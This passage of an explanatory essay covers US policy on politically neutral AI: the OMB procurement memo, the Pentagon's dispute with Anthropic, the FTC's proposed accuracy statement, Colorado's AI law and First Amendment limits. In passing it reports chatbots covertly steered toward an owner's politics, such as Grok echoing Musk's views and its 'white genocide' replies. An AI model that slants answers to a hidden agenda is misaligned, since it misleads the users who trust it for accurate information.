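Trump wrote that the government should be slow to regulate how models sold to private customers work, and the order applies only to federal purchases. It could still affect other users, because a company that sells one model to everybody would have to make a separate version for the government or change the one the public uses.

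### What vendors must disclose

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, and issued the memo, numbered M-26-04, on 11 December 2025. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

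- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides that help people use the product properly
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles.

An agency that plans to use the model in a sensitive way, for example to answer the public's questions, can also request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as those that use pairs of political prompts. It may also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. This question covers changes that a Chinese developer made to satisfy its regulator and changes that an American developer made to comply with California's rules.

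Vought said agencies should avoid requiring sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), "where practicable", which does not completely prohibit them from demanding trade secrets. He set no score that a model must reach, so two agencies could read the same documents and disagree about whether the model is neutral.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report biased answers. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The memo does not bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. When Vought restated the neutrality principle, he left out the words "such as DEI", which makes his version more even-handed, but he was carrying out Trump's order and could not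 amend it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government has since clashed with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over military use of the company's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology.

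In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

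Every developer can influence its own models, at least until it hands them over. If that ability alone justifies excluding a supplier, a government could exclude any company whose politics it dislikes without having to show that the company's models are slanted.

### The Federal Trade Commission's argument

On the day Vought issued his memo, Trump signed another order, which directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how consumer law applies when states require companies to alter "truthful" AI output. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Its response, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared as a proposal in July and covers models sold to anyone. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis,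 sets out the reasoning, which in outline is:

1. AI companies tell consumers, explicitly or by implication, that their models try to do what users ask and answer accurately.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect that a model is not serving some other aim.
3. A company that secretly steers its model towards an ideological aim defeats that expectation and so deceives them.
4. The company can avoid deceiving them by disclosing the aim prominently enough to change what they expect.

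The FTC gives an example of deception in which a company trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". Hallucinations, in which a model makes something up because of its technical limits, don't count as this kind of deception, but a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they happen.

Grok's changed answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation fits the argument well, because xAI markets Grok as "truth-seeking" and users could not tell from the new answer that Elon Musk had objected to the old one. GPT-5.5's left lean is a poor fit because there is no good evidence that OpenAI intended it. Gab would probably be safe, because it openly advertises Arya as conservative.

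The proposal could also affect ordinary alignment training. According to the FTC, companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses may violate Section 5 (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). Avoiding discrimination has been part of the usual definition of a harmless model since 2021. Developers mostly disclose this aim publicly, but few users read a company's published rules, and the FTC would not accept a disclosure buried in the terms of service.

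The Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August, a month after public comments closed, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would not be a binding rule, and the law firm BCLP (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. However, Section 5 itself is binding, so the FTC could already test its reasoning in court by suing a company.

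The FTC's subpoenas to AI companies in October seem to have little to do with ideology. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The marketing documents could matter later, because the FTC's argument about slant starts from what companies promise. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that the company warned the investigation could lead to design changes to its models.

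### Colorado's law

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act is the FTC's main example of a state law that could push companies into deception. The original version gave AI companies broad duties to avoid outputs that could cause a disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group even if nobody intended them. Colorado had already repealed those rules when the FTC published its proposal, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

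The replacement takes effect in January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, and excludes systems not intended for such decisions. It therefore would not normally cover a general chatbot's essay on immigration. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses that use the systems must notify the people affected. When somebody sues under existing discrimination law, the new law determines how to divide fault between the developer and its customer.

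The FTC objects that an AI company could still be liable for discrimination by its customers. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might adjust the rankings to avoid lawsuits. This would mislead an employer who expected to see the best-qualified applicants first, and complying with Colorado's law would be no defence. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) also claimed that federal law overrides such a state law "to the extent it conflicts" with the federal scheme.

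The weak point in this argument is that Colorado does not require anyone to hide the adjustment. The software company could comply with both laws by telling employers exactly what it had done. In a joint comment, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception.

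The groups also argue that a policy statement can't override state law, because only Congress, or an agency using power Congress gave it, can do that. They cite a 2010 case in which a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Communications Commission order against the internet provider Comcast. The commission had tried to enforce principles from one of its own policy statements, and the court held that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority".

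The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. If hiring software learned from managers who undervalued women, removing that bias would make its rankings both fairer and more accurate. Fairness and accuracy can conflict in other cases, such as when a lender wants equal approval rates for two groups that repay loans at different rates. The FTC would have a reasonable complaint if a company concealed such a trade-off.

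Some critics of the proposal agree with the FTC about state laws. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks these laws raise free-speech problems. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, written for the free-market think tank, Purnell and Thierer (2026) believe Colorado overstepped by requiring AI systems to incorporate an ideology. But they think the FTC confuses a state imposing an ideology with a company choosing one, which they consider the company's legal right.

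### Whether consumers have a complaint

The FTC has offered very little evidence that anyone was deceived. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objects that the FTC's proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or misled consumer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that the FTC cites no survey, study or complaint data about what users expect, although it requires companies to back up their claims with evidence.

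The three groups also argue against the FTC from its own footnotes, which quote xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The groups say that companies openly compete on such differences, so consumers have reason to expect the products to behave differently. This is their least convincing point, because neither slogan would lead a user to suspect a hidden political aim, and a promise of truth makes such an aim more misleading.

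There is a good case for some consumer protection. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people depend on them for information, though it considers the proposed policy statement incomplete. Users can't inspect a model's training or, usually, its system prompt. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues built shows how easily an operator can hide a political aim. A company that sold such a chatbot as an impartial assistant would be deceiving its customers by almost any definition.

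Even the three groups accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company promises one thing and secretly designs its product to do another. The disagreement is largely about how specific the promise must be. The FTC has already acted against Workado for misrepresenting the accuracy of a tool that detects AI-written text, and against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. Officials could check those claims without taking a political position. A promise that a chatbot is "accurate" is much vaguer when the chatbot discusses everything from tax law to affirmative action.

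### The government as judge of truth

The FTC needs some idea of the accurate answer before it can decide that a company has suppressed accuracy. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), another law firm's analysis, argues that the proposal misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. A base model can't serve as the standard because it imitates its source text, including the errors. Every later stage of training involves human choices, so the FTC would have to decide which ones are distortions. It concedes that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

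Official views can also be wrong. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now describes that conclusion as "not an evidence-based claim". A chatbot that followed the scientific evidence would contradict the government judging its accuracy. The three groups warn that a later administration could apply the same power to answers about climate science or American history.

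Most of the critics therefore rely on the First Amendment, which prevents the government from restricting speech because of the views it expresses. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that social media companies engage in protected expression when they choose which posts to display, and that it is not the government's job to decide how private expression should be balanced. The three groups compare the proposal to an order requiring any newspaper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a prominent warning. Purnell and Thierer compare chatbots to video games, which often promote political or social values without any notice on the box. The Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection in 2011.

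These precedents are strong but don't settle the matter. *Moody* concerned posts that people had written, and the Court sent the cases back to lower courts without a final ruling on the disputed laws. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a decision that a company leaves to an AI tool is still the company's expression. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat its chatbot's output as speech.

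Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is only targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That argument works if the FTC can prove the deception from a company's own records. If a company advertised an impartial chatbot while its managers told staff to make the answers favour one party, a court could find the advertisement false without deciding which party was right. But if the only evidence were the chatbot's answers, the FTC would have to rely on its own political judgement to show that they were slanted.

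### Whether a state can require neutrality without taking a side

A swap test works on rules as well as models. A neutral rule against hidden ideology should read the same whichever ideology a company hides. The general wording of Trump's order and the FTC's proposal mostly passes, since a model secretly trained to promote nationalism would also break it. The examples fail, because Trump names DEI and the FTC warns about "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'". A company trying to avoid trouble would conclude from these examples that it should worry about seeming left-wing.

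Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF expect enforcement to be one-sided too. They contrast the government's treatment of Anthropic with its treatment of xAI, which faced no FTC action over Grok's "white genocide" replies or antisemitic posts and soon afterwards won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. The contract is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received defence contracts of the same size that summer. The lack of FTC action is stronger evidence, because Grok's behaviour is among the clearest examples of what the FTC says it wants to prevent.

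A government can also influence companies without winning a case, because an FTC investigation is expensive and a developer might move its model to the right to avoid one. Critics call this informal pressure jawboning. Purnell and Thierer find it ironic that the Trump administration has condemned European governments for pressuring American companies over online speech.

Some requirements would involve much less political judgement. A government buying a model could require it to write equally good speeches for and against gun control, and could test this with mirror-image prompts without deciding who is right about guns. It could also require the model to report well-established facts whichever party they embarrass, though officials would have to choose those facts.

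The same rule would be harder to justify if it applied to the whole market. The three groups argue that even a perfectly balanced neutrality standard would then be viewpoint discrimination, because it would forbid companies to build models with a viewpoint. Citizens may reasonably want a socialist chatbot or a Catholic one. The groups accept that the purchasing order may well be lawful, since a government can generally decide what speech to adopt as its own. China's rules are an extreme example of what can happen when a state decides which political answers every company may offer.

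### Whether a duty to disclose avoids the problem

Under a disclosure rule, a company could keep its model's viewpoint as long as it told users. Purnell and Thierer argue that the government would still have to judge ideology, because the FTC would need to compare a company's stated ideology with its model's answers to check that the disclosure was honest.

The FTC wants companies to disclose any ideological aims that would otherwise mislead users, and to do so more prominently the further those aims depart from what users expect. A company that trains its model not to produce racist text might regard that training as part of making the model accurate and safe. If it had to announce that it had put ideology before accuracy, it would be endorsing the government's description of its work. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require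 "purely factual and uncontroversial information" from businesses, but this announcement would be neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

Companies could instead publish documents they already have. The three groups think a duty to publish system prompts might survive a constitutional challenge, because the text already exists and nobody has to agree on whether it is biased. They cite research by Anna Neumann and colleagues in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. Trump's purchasing order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing them.

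However, a system prompt cannot reveal a slant that comes from training, and it would not have explained why Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions. Test results would reveal more, but a government that required a bias score would have to choose the test, and therefore a definition of neutrality. Scores can depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 looked far more one-sided with the Washington Post's instructions than without them. The three groups think current benchmarks are too unreliable for a legal mandate but could help check companies' voluntary claims.

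A narrower rule would require companies to publish their system prompts and any bias tests they have already run, along with the methods. Officials would only need to check that the documents were genuine and complete. Under that rule, users could have read xAI's instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, and no official would have had to decide whether those accusations were true.
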